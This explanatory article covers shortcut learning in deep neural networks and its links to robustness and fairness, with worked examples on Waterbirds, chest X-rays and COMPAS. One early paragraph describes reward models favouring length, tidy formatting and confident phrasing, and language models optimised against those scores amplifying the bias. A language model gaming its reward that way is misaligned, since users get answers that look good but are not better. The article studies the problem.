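# Overcoming shortcut learning as a route to fair, robust and trustworthy deep learning

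## What is shortcut learning, and what is overcoming it meant to achieve?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve a task by a rule that works on data like its training data but fails on other data. The term mostly concerns deep neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple connected units. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (weights) until the network's outputs match a large set of labelled examples. If most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, a network may learn to identify cows by detecting grass. It would then label cows in fields correctly but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

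Researchers had long known cases of shortcut learning under other names, among them dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped these cases together in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their examples include a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from, and a language model that picked the right argument by detecting the word "not". They argued that these are symptoms of a single problem, which is an obstacle to fair, robust, deployable and trustworthy machine learning.

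Shortcut learning persists in newer models. Developers now train language models partly with reward models, separate networks that score answers for quality. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how reward models come to favour length, tidy formatting and confident phrasing over the quality of the answer. Developers then optimise the language model for high scores, so the bias can grow during training.

### From all possible rules to the intended one

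Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by elimination and illustrate it with a small experiment. They made simple images, each with one star or one moon. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. They trained a three-layer fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, on these images. The network did very well on new images that followed the same pattern. When an object's position no longer indicated its class, performance dropped to random guessing, because the network had learned where stars and moons appear but nothing usable about what they look like.

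The taxonomy starts from every possible decision rule, that is, every way of assigning a class to an image, and narrows it down:

1. Most rules do not even fit the training data. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" is one of them, because both objects contain white pixels.
2. Some rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. These are cases of overfitting.
3. Some rules also pass a test on new images from the same source, which is called an in-distribution test. In the toy example at least three rules do: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels (moons are smaller than stars).
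4. The intended solution, here the rule based on shape, also works on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data.

A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third level but not the fourth. An in-distribution test, the kind most benchmarks used in 2020, therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. That requires a test on which the candidate rules give different answers. For instance, varying the size of the objects at random would rule out pixel counting, but not shape or location.

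How easy a rule is to learn depends on the model as well as on the data. In this experiment, neither height nor left-right position alone separates the stars from the moons, so the network had to combine the two. That rule is not especially simple, but it was still easier than shape for a network in which each pixel has its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

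Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the model is in use. This definition is clean, but it excludes the stars and moons example, where the network used location even though shape alone fixes the label and location adds no information. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three usages in the literature. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it fails under a distribution shift (a change in the data between training and use), some if its link to the label is not causal, and some if tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can overturn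 it. Their own definition combines ease of learning with incorrectness. They prove from it that wherever a fully correct feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature, which makes "shortcut" nearly a synonym for "error". The definition based on failure under a distribution shift is narrower and has the practical advantage of being testable.

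The definition of a shortcut also depends on what people intend a model to learn. Nothing in the training images made shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that people use machine learning for complex problems because they mostly cannot write the intended rule down.

Machine-learning researchers commonly call an association between a feature and the label spurious if it holds in the training data but not in general, while statisticians use the term for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how machine-learning researchers decide in practice which correlations count as spurious. They began with 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a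 correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it did not generalise, because a human would not use it, or because it was harmful.

One of these objections can apply to a cue when another does not. Tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated only because the phase of the moon drives both, but the correlation is stable, so a tide forecast could reasonably use it. In medicine, designers may want a rule that beats the doctor's, so likeness to human judgement is the wrong standard there. A demographic cue that predicts the label equally well everywhere is an awkward case for fairness. Many people would object to its use, but it does not fail under any shift, so it is not a shortcut by the 2020 definition.

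### Why networks learn shortcuts

A model can learn a shortcut only if its training data contain the cue. Often the cue is there because it reflects a real pattern. Cows spend much of their time on grass, so a larger collection of ordinary cow photographs will contain the same association.

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. This rewards any cue that is enough to classify those examples, and nothing in the objective favours a complete account of what a cow or a cat is. Standard image networks rely heavily on surface texture, which is usually enough, so they classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the most common measure of error, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

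Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that ordinary training leads a network to use a shortcut even when the shortcut adds no information to the intended feature. They attribute this to the fact that training favours large margins, where the margin is how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. An additional cue that agrees with the label increases the margin for most examples, even when the network could classify all of them without that cue.

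Finally, optimisation favours features that are easy to learn. In an experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on joined pairs of pictures, either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change the predictions. Larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) made no difference. However, by keeping the highest-ranked components of what a network had learned, the 2026 work obtained networks that do use the vehicle.

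"Easy" can end up meaning only "whatever the network learned". In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave it an independent meaning by separating a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature, which they made more available by scaling it up. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and scaled up 64-fold, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

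Size in the image has the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the class. A standard image network (ResNet-18) relied more on the colour of the larger circle, even when the square's colour was the better predictor. This may partly explain why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, rather than on the objects in front of them. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks similarly rely on a few coarse components of the image in tasks where texture matters, although the many fine-grained ones predict better.

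In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved how the preference arises in a case small enough to analyse from start to finish. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two: it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone carries any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one batch of examples after another.

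Early in training, the weights that pick up the shortcut and those that pick up the XOR signal both grow geometrically. But the shortcut has a large head start, because the initial push on the signal is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, and soon the output follows the third number. The signal then stalls because the network already classifies the aligned cases (those where the shortcut points to the right label) by a wide margin, and examples with a wide margin contribute almost nothing to further updates. Aligned cases make up nearly all the data, so little is left to drive the learning of XOR. The same reason probably holds well beyond this model. As *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned cases and to 0% on misaligned ones, even with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

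The proof applies only when the shortcut is almost perfect, meaning that λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log *d*. When LaBonte and Muthukumar fixed λ at a large enough value in simulations, some units later learned the signal, while others kept the shortcut. So the theorem is good evidence about why networks learn shortcuts first, but whether they keep relying on them depends on how many misaligned cases the data contain.

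Li and colleagues observed the same order on coloured handwritten digits, where networks learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. They also found that smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced the bias towards colour. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which a network moves from a simple feature to a complex one only when the gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity.

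### The thesis of 2020 and its hedges

Geirhos and colleagues conclude with their main claim, that shortcut learning is "one of the key roadblocks" to fair, robust, deployable and trustworthy machine learning. They add that overcoming it entirely "may potentially be impossible", but that any progress will bring learned solutions closer to intended ones. They are more tentative about the benefits. They write that closer alignment "holds the promise" of machines that behave much more reliably far from their training experience, and that decisions "would become more transparent", which would make biases easier to find and remove. They are most cautious about fairness, linking "some—but not all" problems of unfair algorithmic decisions to shortcuts.

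The paper's one unhedged claim is that fewer shortcuts mean less mismatch between the learned and the intended rule. This is close to true by definition, because a shortcut is such a mismatch. Whether less mismatch also brings the listed benefits is an empirical question that the paper does not test. It is a perspective article, and its own experiment is the one with stars and moons. The benefits are better considered separately, since one could hold and another fail.

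The argument for robustness is the most direct, because a shortcut by definition fails out of distribution. But there are several kinds of robustness, and a model that stops relying on backgrounds could still fail on blurred images. The tests that Geirhos and colleagues recommend include unfamiliar backgrounds, 15 kinds of image corruption such as noise and blur, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input designed to flip the prediction. They call adversarial vulnerability "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning.

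For fairness, their leading example is a hiring tool at Amazon that learned to infer applicants' gender. They also count it as a shortcut strategy when a model fits the majority group well but has high error rates for everyone else. The two mechanisms are different, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

They do not define deployability, but they probably mean that performance measured before release should predict performance in use, since they observe that real-world data rarely come from the same distribution as the test set. They give transparency only one sentence and no experiment. Their reasoning seems to be that if a model uses the features people intended, people know what it relies on. They do not define trustworthiness either, but it presumably depends on all the other goals.

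The journal version, Geirhos et al. (2020), adds a recommendation to ask whether a task should be solved at all before asking whether a network can solve it. Shortcuts can make a harmful task look perfectly solvable, as when a model assesses credit from sensitive demographic data. This is another limit on the thesis, because a model can follow the intended rule exactly even when the intention is bad.

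### How to measure the promised benefits

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. Another is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one subgroup for each combination of label and suspect attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, and the background usually matches the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Models trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and the suspect attribute was gender, they reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst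 group. With two possible answers, 41.1% is worse than random guessing, as one would expect if the model follows the wrong cue.

Many medical studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Fairness measures compare groups defined by a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. An invented example shows how they differ. A screening model examines 100 people in group A, of whom 50 are ill, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 are ill. In group A it flags 40 of the ill and 5 of the healthy. In group B it flags 16 of the ill and 8 of the healthy.

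| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of ill people the model flags | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of healthy people the model flags | 10% | 10% |
| Equalized odds | Both rates are the same in every group | holds | holds |
| Demographic parity | The model flags the same share of every group | 45% | 24% (fails) |
| Calibration by group | A given score means the same actual risk in every group (here: share of flagged people who are ill) | 89% | 67% (fails) |
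| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any subgroup of attribute and label | 80% (the ill) | 80% (the ill) |

A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a chosen error rate. By equalized odds the gaps in this example are zero.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity. They criticised demographic parity because it lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the decision-maker selects the same proportion of each, and because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the outcome is more common in one group. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome. A weaker version, equal opportunity, equalises only the true-positive rate. When applied to scores instead of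 yes-or-no decisions, equalized odds is called separation in *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

Strictly, calibration by group applies to scores. For example, 30% of the people in each group with a risk score of 0.3 should turn out to be ill. The table uses the nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no flag.

Calibration fails in the example because equalized odds holds while the groups have different rates of illness. If a fraction *p* of a group is ill, the share of flagged people who are ill is *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different *p*, this share must differ between them unless the model flags no one who is healthy or no one who is ill. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the general version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs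 in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score calibrated within each group can also have the same average in both groups among people who have the outcome, and among people who don't, only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that the statistically optimal score is calibrated for every group but will generally have unequal error rates where the outcome is more common in one group than in another. A model can therefore have a fairness gap without relying on a shortcut.

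Worst-group accuracy limits how far a model can depart from equalized odds when the subgroups are defined by the protected attribute and a binary label. The subgroup accuracies are then each protected group's true-positive rate and one minus its false-positive rate. If worst-group accuracy is 95%, neither rate can differ between protected groups by more than 5 percentage points. If it is 60%, the rates could differ by up to 40 points, though the actual gap may be smaller.

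All the fairness measures in the table depend only on the predictions, the true outcomes and group membership, not on which features the model used. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious. This limitation matters for the 2020 thesis because two models can have identical rates in every group even if one uses signs of the disease and the other uses features that identify the hospital. To find out whether a fairness gap comes from a shortcut, researchers have to change the cue, or the model's access to it, and see whether the gap changes.

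## Why would avoiding shortcuts make a model both more robust and fairer?

Geirhos and colleagues link robustness and fairness by viewing membership of a protected group as a "domain indicator". A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own peculiarities, such as a particular hospital or camera. A diagnosis should not change because the scan came from another hospital, and by the same reasoning it should not be biased against a minority.

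On this view, a demographic shortcut makes a model both less robust and less fair. Suppose a model has learned that women in its training data usually have pneumonia. It will fail in places where most women do not have pneumonia, and even where most do, it makes different mistakes about women and men. Removing the shortcut should therefore improve both, but whether it does depends on how the data were generated and which fairness measure is used.

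### Protected groups as environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) matches individual methods from robustness research with counterparts in fairness research. Researchers in both fields try to equalise some statistic across environments or groups, so a technique from one field often has a counterpart in the other. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, aims to learn internal features such that examples with the same feature values have the same label frequency in every environment. If the environments are protected groups and the feature is a single score, this condition is calibration by group. Other methods equalise the average prediction across environments among examples with the same true label, which corresponds to equalized odds. Both are reasonable readings of "robust", but the corresponding fairness criteria usually conflict,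 so the word is about as ambiguous as "fair".

Creager and colleagues also devised a method for data without recorded environments. They first train an ordinary model. Then they search for the split of the training examples into two environments that makes this model look least invariant, meaning that the same score goes with very different label frequencies in each. If the model relies on a shortcut, the split tends to separate examples where the shortcut matches the label from examples where it doesn't. Finally, they train a new model to do well in both environments.

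They tried this on a standard robustness problem (Waterbirds) and on two problems with protected groups. One was detecting toxic online comments, where ordinary models do badly on comments associated with certain identity groups. The other was predicting income from US census records, which they resampled so that 94% of men and 6% of women had the high-income label in the training data, with the pattern reversed in the test data.

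| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Inferred environments | Training with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Census income, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

The same procedure helped with both bird backgrounds and demographic groups, which is decent evidence that the two problems have something in common. The census result is optimistic, since Creager and colleagues used test data to choose the settings for every method they compared. The procedure also depends on the first model having learned the shortcut. On coloured digits with few wrong labels, ordinary training already relied on shape, and the procedure did worse than ordinary training.

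### The causal argument

In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove the parallel between robustness and fairness under certain conditions. In anti-causal prediction, a model infers a cause from its effects, such as pneumonia from the changes it produces in a chest X-ray.

Let Y be the disease, V the patient's sex and X the image. The causal graph is:

Y → X\* → X ← V

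X\* stands for the signs of disease. Pneumonia (Y) affects the image only through X\*, while sex (V) affects it directly. The right formula would recover X\* exactly from the image, but nobody knows it. Y and V are also correlated, perhaps because of how a hospital selects its patients, although neither causes the other.

If only the correlation between sex and pneumonia changes, the share of women among pneumonia patients can take any value from 0 to 1, and so can the share among healthy patients. Pneumonia and women's chests still look the same on an X-ray, and the overall frequency of pneumonia stays fixed. Each pair of shares defines a possible population. A model is risk invariant if its risk, meaning its average loss, is the same in all of these populations.

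Makar and D'Amour's first proposition is that a model is risk invariant over this family if it satisfies separation (equalized odds applied to scores) in the training data. In the proof, R_vy is the model's average loss among people with attribute *v* and true label *y*.

1. Within one such cell, images arise in the same way in every population of the family, so R_vy is the same everywhere.
2. The overall risk is a weighted average of the four cells: R = Σ_y P(*y*) · [P(V=0 | *y*) · R_0y + P(V=1 | *y*) · R_1y]. Only the weights P(V | *y*) differ between populations.
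3. The loss depends only on the score and the true label. Under separation the scores of people with label *y* have the same distribution in both groups, so R_0y = R_1y.
4. The two weights in the bracket add up to 1, so the bracket equals R_0y whatever the weights are. Nothing that varies is left in the formula.

With 0-1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the argument also runs backwards. The bracket can be rewritten as R_0y + P(V=1 | *y*) · (R_1y − R_0y). It stays constant for every possible weight only if R_1y = R_0y. For ill people R_vy is the share the model misses, or one minus the true-positive rate. For healthy people it is the false-positive rate. Equal values in both groups are exactly what equalized odds requires. So for yes-or-no decisions, robustness to this kind of shift and equalized odds are the same property. (For other losses the reverse argument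 gives only equal average losses, which is weaker than separation.)

A predictor's risk can be constant without being low. A coin flip, for example, is risk invariant and satisfies equalized odds. According to the second proposition, the best risk-invariant predictor is the probability of disease given X\*. It satisfies separation because, among people with the same disease status, X\* carries no information about sex. It is also the best predictor of any kind in a population where sex and disease are unrelated.

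This complicates the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A model that satisfies separation generally loses accuracy on data like the training data, because the most accurate predictor there uses sex. But among models whose performance holds up across the family, the best one satisfies separation. By contrast, Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant predictor violates demographic parity wherever the disease is more common in one group.

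### The pneumonia experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested these predictions on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They kept the 21,232 studies that showed either definite pneumonia or no abnormality, and held out 30% of them for testing. They left many healthy women out of the training data, so that 30% of the remaining cases had pneumonia, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. As a result, about 79% of the women in the training data had pneumonia, against 5% of the men. Six test populations had the same frequency of pneumonia but differed in the share of cases that were either women with pneumonia or healthy men, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

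They trained one image network in four ways:

- Ordinary training.
- A conditional penalty, which discourages differences between women's and men's internal representations within each label. This targets separation directly.
- A reweighted penalty, which first gives rare combinations more weight, so that sex and pneumonia are no longer correlated, and then discourages overall differences between women and men. An ill man counts about 6.6 times and an ill woman about 0.4 times.
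- A parity penalty, which discourages overall differences without reweighting and so aims at demographic parity.

Ordinary training gave the best AUROC on data like the training data, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and reversed. The reweighted penalty gave a somewhat lower AUROC there but did better in the populations least like the training data. The parity penalty overcorrected, and the network came to use sex in the opposite direction.

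To measure robustness, Makar and D'Amour took the difference between a model's highest and lowest loss across the six populations. Models with a smaller difference also came closer to equalized odds, as the theory predicts. They did not consistently come closer to demographic parity. Surprisingly, models trained with the reweighted penalty came closer to equalized odds than those trained with the conditional penalty, which targets it directly. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples, since splitting each training batch of 64 images by label leaves few images for comparing women with men.

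The experiment supports the theory in a case built to satisfy its assumptions. It covers one medical dataset, one attribute and four training methods, and the researchers created the correlation themselves. The six populations are also a weaker test than the full family would be, because as the share of women among the ill went up, their share among the healthy went down by the same amount. A model that made more mistakes about women in both classes could have the same average loss on all six populations if those mistakes were in the right proportions. Robustness tests of this design can therefore miss a model that is worse for one group, so it helps that Makar and D'Amour measured equalized odds separately.

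### What a shortcut gains and costs

An invented example shows the trade-off. Patients fall into two equally large groups, and half of all patients are ill. In the training data, 90% of ill patients belong to group 1 and 90% of healthy patients belong to group 2. These cases are aligned, and the other 10% are misaligned. Model A ignores the group and is right in 80% of cases for both ill and healthy patients in each group. Model B uses signs of the group and is right in 95% of aligned cases but 55% of misaligned ones.

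| Share of aligned cases | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 10% | 80% | 59% |

B scores 11 points higher than A in the training population, so anyone who tests only on similar data will choose B. A is better when fewer than 62.5% of cases are aligned.

B is right on 95% of aligned cases but only 55% of misaligned ones, which makes it both fragile and unfair by equalized odds. Ill people are aligned cases in group 1 and misaligned cases in group 2, so B finds 95% of them in group 1 and 55% in group 2, a gap of 40 points in true-positive rate. B also wrongly flags 45% of healthy people in group 1 and 5% in group 2. A has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups.

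So far A looks better on everything except accuracy in the training population. But it also matters what a positive result means for a patient in that population, where 90% of people in group 1 are ill and only 10% in group 2 are.

| In the training population | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 95% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 45% | 5% |
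| Share of positive results that are right | 97% | 31% | 95% | 55% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 69% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

A positive result from A is right about 97% of the time in group 1 but only 31% of the time in group 2. Of the people in group 1 whom A classifies as healthy, 69% are ill. B has the same problem to a smaller degree. A rule that ignored the image and classified everyone in group 1 as ill would be right 90% of the time in this population, which is well above A's accuracy and almost as high as B's.

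This is extreme because the groups differ so much in how often they are ill. If half of each group were ill, a positive result from A would be right 80% of the time in both groups. A would then have equal error rates and equally meaningful results, and B would have neither.

### Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

No cleverer version of A could avoid this cost without being perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the same relation as the earlier formula for the share of flagged people who are ill, but solved it for the false-positive rate:

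FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · (1 − FNR)

PPV is the share of positive results that are correct, and FNR is one minus the true-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their false-positive rates are proportional to *p* / (1 − *p*).

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. The company replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides were right about the numbers. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With these rates, equal positive predictive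 values and equal false-negative rates would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The disparity therefore doesn't show whether COMPAS relied on a demographic shortcut.

The core of the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues for scores starts with a score that is calibrated within each group, so that the average score in a group equals *p*, the share of the group with the outcome. Suppose also that people without the outcome have the same average score *x* in both groups, and people with it have the same average score *y*. Each group must then satisfy (1 − *p*) · *x* + *p* · *y* = *p*. For a given *p* this equation describes a line, and the lines for two groups with different *p* cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so requiring only near-equality does not avoid the problem.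 Their result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

For the 2020 thesis, this means that avoiding a demographic shortcut cannot make a model fair in every sense. Under Makar and D'Amour's conditions, the model satisfies equalized odds, but its scores are usually no longer calibrated within each group. Developers can recalibrate the scores separately for each group, but then group membership influences the decision again.

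The conflict also affects the choice of robustness method. If protected groups differ in how often they are ill, the same signs of disease imply different risks in each group. Invariant risk minimisation with these groups as environments would then penalise the intended solution, a model that uses only the signs of disease.

### Which fairness measure reveals a demographic shortcut?

Group fairness measures compare averages, but counterfactual fairness is closer to what people usually mean by not using an attribute. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group. No one can observe this directly, and the counterfactual can be hard to define. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) illustrates the second problem with a Black defendant named Bob. It is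 unclear whether a white Bob would have white parents but live in the same neighbourhood, or would also have grown up somewhere else.

Anthis and Veitch ask which group fairness measure would show counterfactual fairness if the causal graph were known. They work through three cases and find that the answer depends on how the group and the label became linked in the data.

Measurement error means that the recorded label is partly wrong in a way that depends on the group. Suppose race does not affect who commits crimes but does affect whose crimes the police report and the courts prosecute. A predictor that uses only the factors that lead to crime, which are then unrelated to race, will flag the same share of each group, so counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity here.

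Selection on the label means that both the outcome and the group affect who ends up in the dataset. For instance, ill people and wealthier people are both more likely to have laboratory tests, so illness and wealth are correlated in a dataset of test results even if they are unrelated in the population. The correlation runs entirely through the label, so it disappears among people with the same label, and the matching measure is equalized odds. Makar and D'Amour used this kind of selection in their experiment when they chose cases by sex and diagnosis.

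Under selection on the predictors, a person's group and inputs affect whether they appear in the data. For example, a bank may have records only of people who chose to work with it. Applicants with the same relevant finances still have the same chance of repaying regardless of group, and the corresponding fairness measure is calibration.

Anthis and Veitch also prove that, for either kind of selection, the counterfactually fair model that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate of all models on unbiased data. For selection on the label, this result requires the label's overall frequency to stay the same. They have no such guarantee for measurement error, because a model trained on wrong labels may never recover the right ones.

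They checked this on census income data with a simulated protected attribute and simulated biases. To build the fair predictor, they trained an ordinary model on the inputs and the attribute, then averaged its predictions for each person under both values of the attribute, weighting each value by its share in the target population.

| Source of the bias | Matching measure | Gap of the fair predictor on that measure | Unbiased accuracy, ordinary model | Unbiased accuracy, fair predictor |
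|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Demographic parity | 0.001 | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the label | Equalized odds | 0.002 | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | Calibration | 0.004 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

On the measures that did not match, the same fair predictors had gaps between 0.08 and 0.82, so an auditor who chose the wrong measure would have called them unfair. The gains in accuracy are small, and with measurement error, a model trained on unbiased data still did clearly better (86.7%). Because the simulation follows the assumed graphs, it confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how often real data look like this.

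### Testing the assumptions

The theorem about equalized odds assumes that the label causes the input, which is plausible for diagnosis from images but less so for forecasts. Makar and D'Amour give the counterexample of predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors, where the input causes the label. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which fairness criteria a statistically optimal model satisfies under different causal graphs. If the inputs cause the outcome, groups differ in their inputs, and the same inputs mean the same risk for everyone, the optimal model needs no information about the group to be calibrated for each one, but its error rates will still generally differ between groups. Credit scoring and the prediction of reoffending are probably closer to this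 case than to the X-ray example, so a gap in error rates between groups is weak evidence of a shortcut there.

The attribute must also not change how the disease affects the image. Makar and D'Amour think this is reasonable for sex and pneumonia, but not for age and heart conditions in an electrocardiogram, because the same condition looks very different in a child and in an adult. Differences in care can have a similar effect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of clinics in different places that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of the disease, so the disease looks different on the scans. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the signs of disease differ between groups, even the optimal model does not in general satisfy separation, and it needs to know the group to be calibrated by group. A model that ignored the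 attribute would then judge some patients' scans by signs that don't fit their group.

Every combination of label and attribute that occurs in use must also occur in training. If no man in the training data had pneumonia, the model could not learn from that data what pneumonia looks like in men. Rare combinations are also a problem, because reweighting then relies heavily on a few examples. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) gives a formula for how quickly combinations become rare as a correlation gets stronger. Let α be the share of the ill who belong to group 1 minus the share of the healthy who do. The ratio of ill to healthy people in group 1 is then about (1 + α) / (1 − α), multiplied by the overall ratio of ill to healthy. When the shares in the two classes mirror each other, as in the invented example, this formula is Bayes' rule. In that example α is 0.8 and the ratio is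 9 to 1. At α = 0.98 it would be 99 to 1. The paper treats the correlation and the imbalance as equivalent in their effect on worst-group accuracy, which is one more reason to expect robustness and fairness problems together.

The input must also reveal the attribute, or there is no demographic shortcut to avoid. Jones and Glocker report that networks could identify patients' groups in eleven medical imaging tasks with AUROCs ranging from 0.64 for sex from photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex from chest X-rays. They then relabelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the altered data. Accuracy dropped significantly only in tasks where the group was easy to identify (AUROC above 0.9), and mostly for the mislabelled group. In the other tasks, the networks could not learn a separate rule for that group, so the other group's correct labels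 largely protected it. Methods that strip group information from a model's internal representation helped the disadvantaged group where the group was easy to identify, but made performance worse for both groups where it was not.

The most important assumption is probably that the link between attribute and label is purely spurious. Anthis and Veitch take this to mean that, once the attribute is known, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect contains all the input's remaining information about the label. Neither the attribute nor the label may influence the other, which excludes attributes that affect the disease. The promised gain in accuracy also requires the link to weaken or disappear when the model is in use. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing group information cannot both change what the model encodes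 and preserve everything useful for prediction. They use this to explain why earlier comparisons on such data found no consistent advantage for these methods over ordinary training.

The training data cannot show whether the link between attribute and label will persist or whether using it is fair. Jones and Glocker note that opposing causal models can fit the same dataset equally well, and that the appropriate method or measure can depend on which model is correct. They recommend that experts in the field first draw the causal graph and decide which paths from attribute to label are unfair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best if those paths were removed.

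## How are shortcuts removed from a model?

Once people have decided which cue a model should not use, developers can change the training data, the loss that training minimises, the features the network computes, the last layer that combines those features, or the model's output scores. Most methods rely on group labels. A group is a combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and need not involve people.

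### Changing the training data

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation between the cue and the label. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, and oversampling repeats examples from the rare groups. Both depend on the number of rare examples. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so subsampling would keep 224 images, 56 from each of four groups. Oversampling would repeat each of the 56 about 62 times to match the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, but a large network can memorise 56 images without learning what a waterbird looks like.

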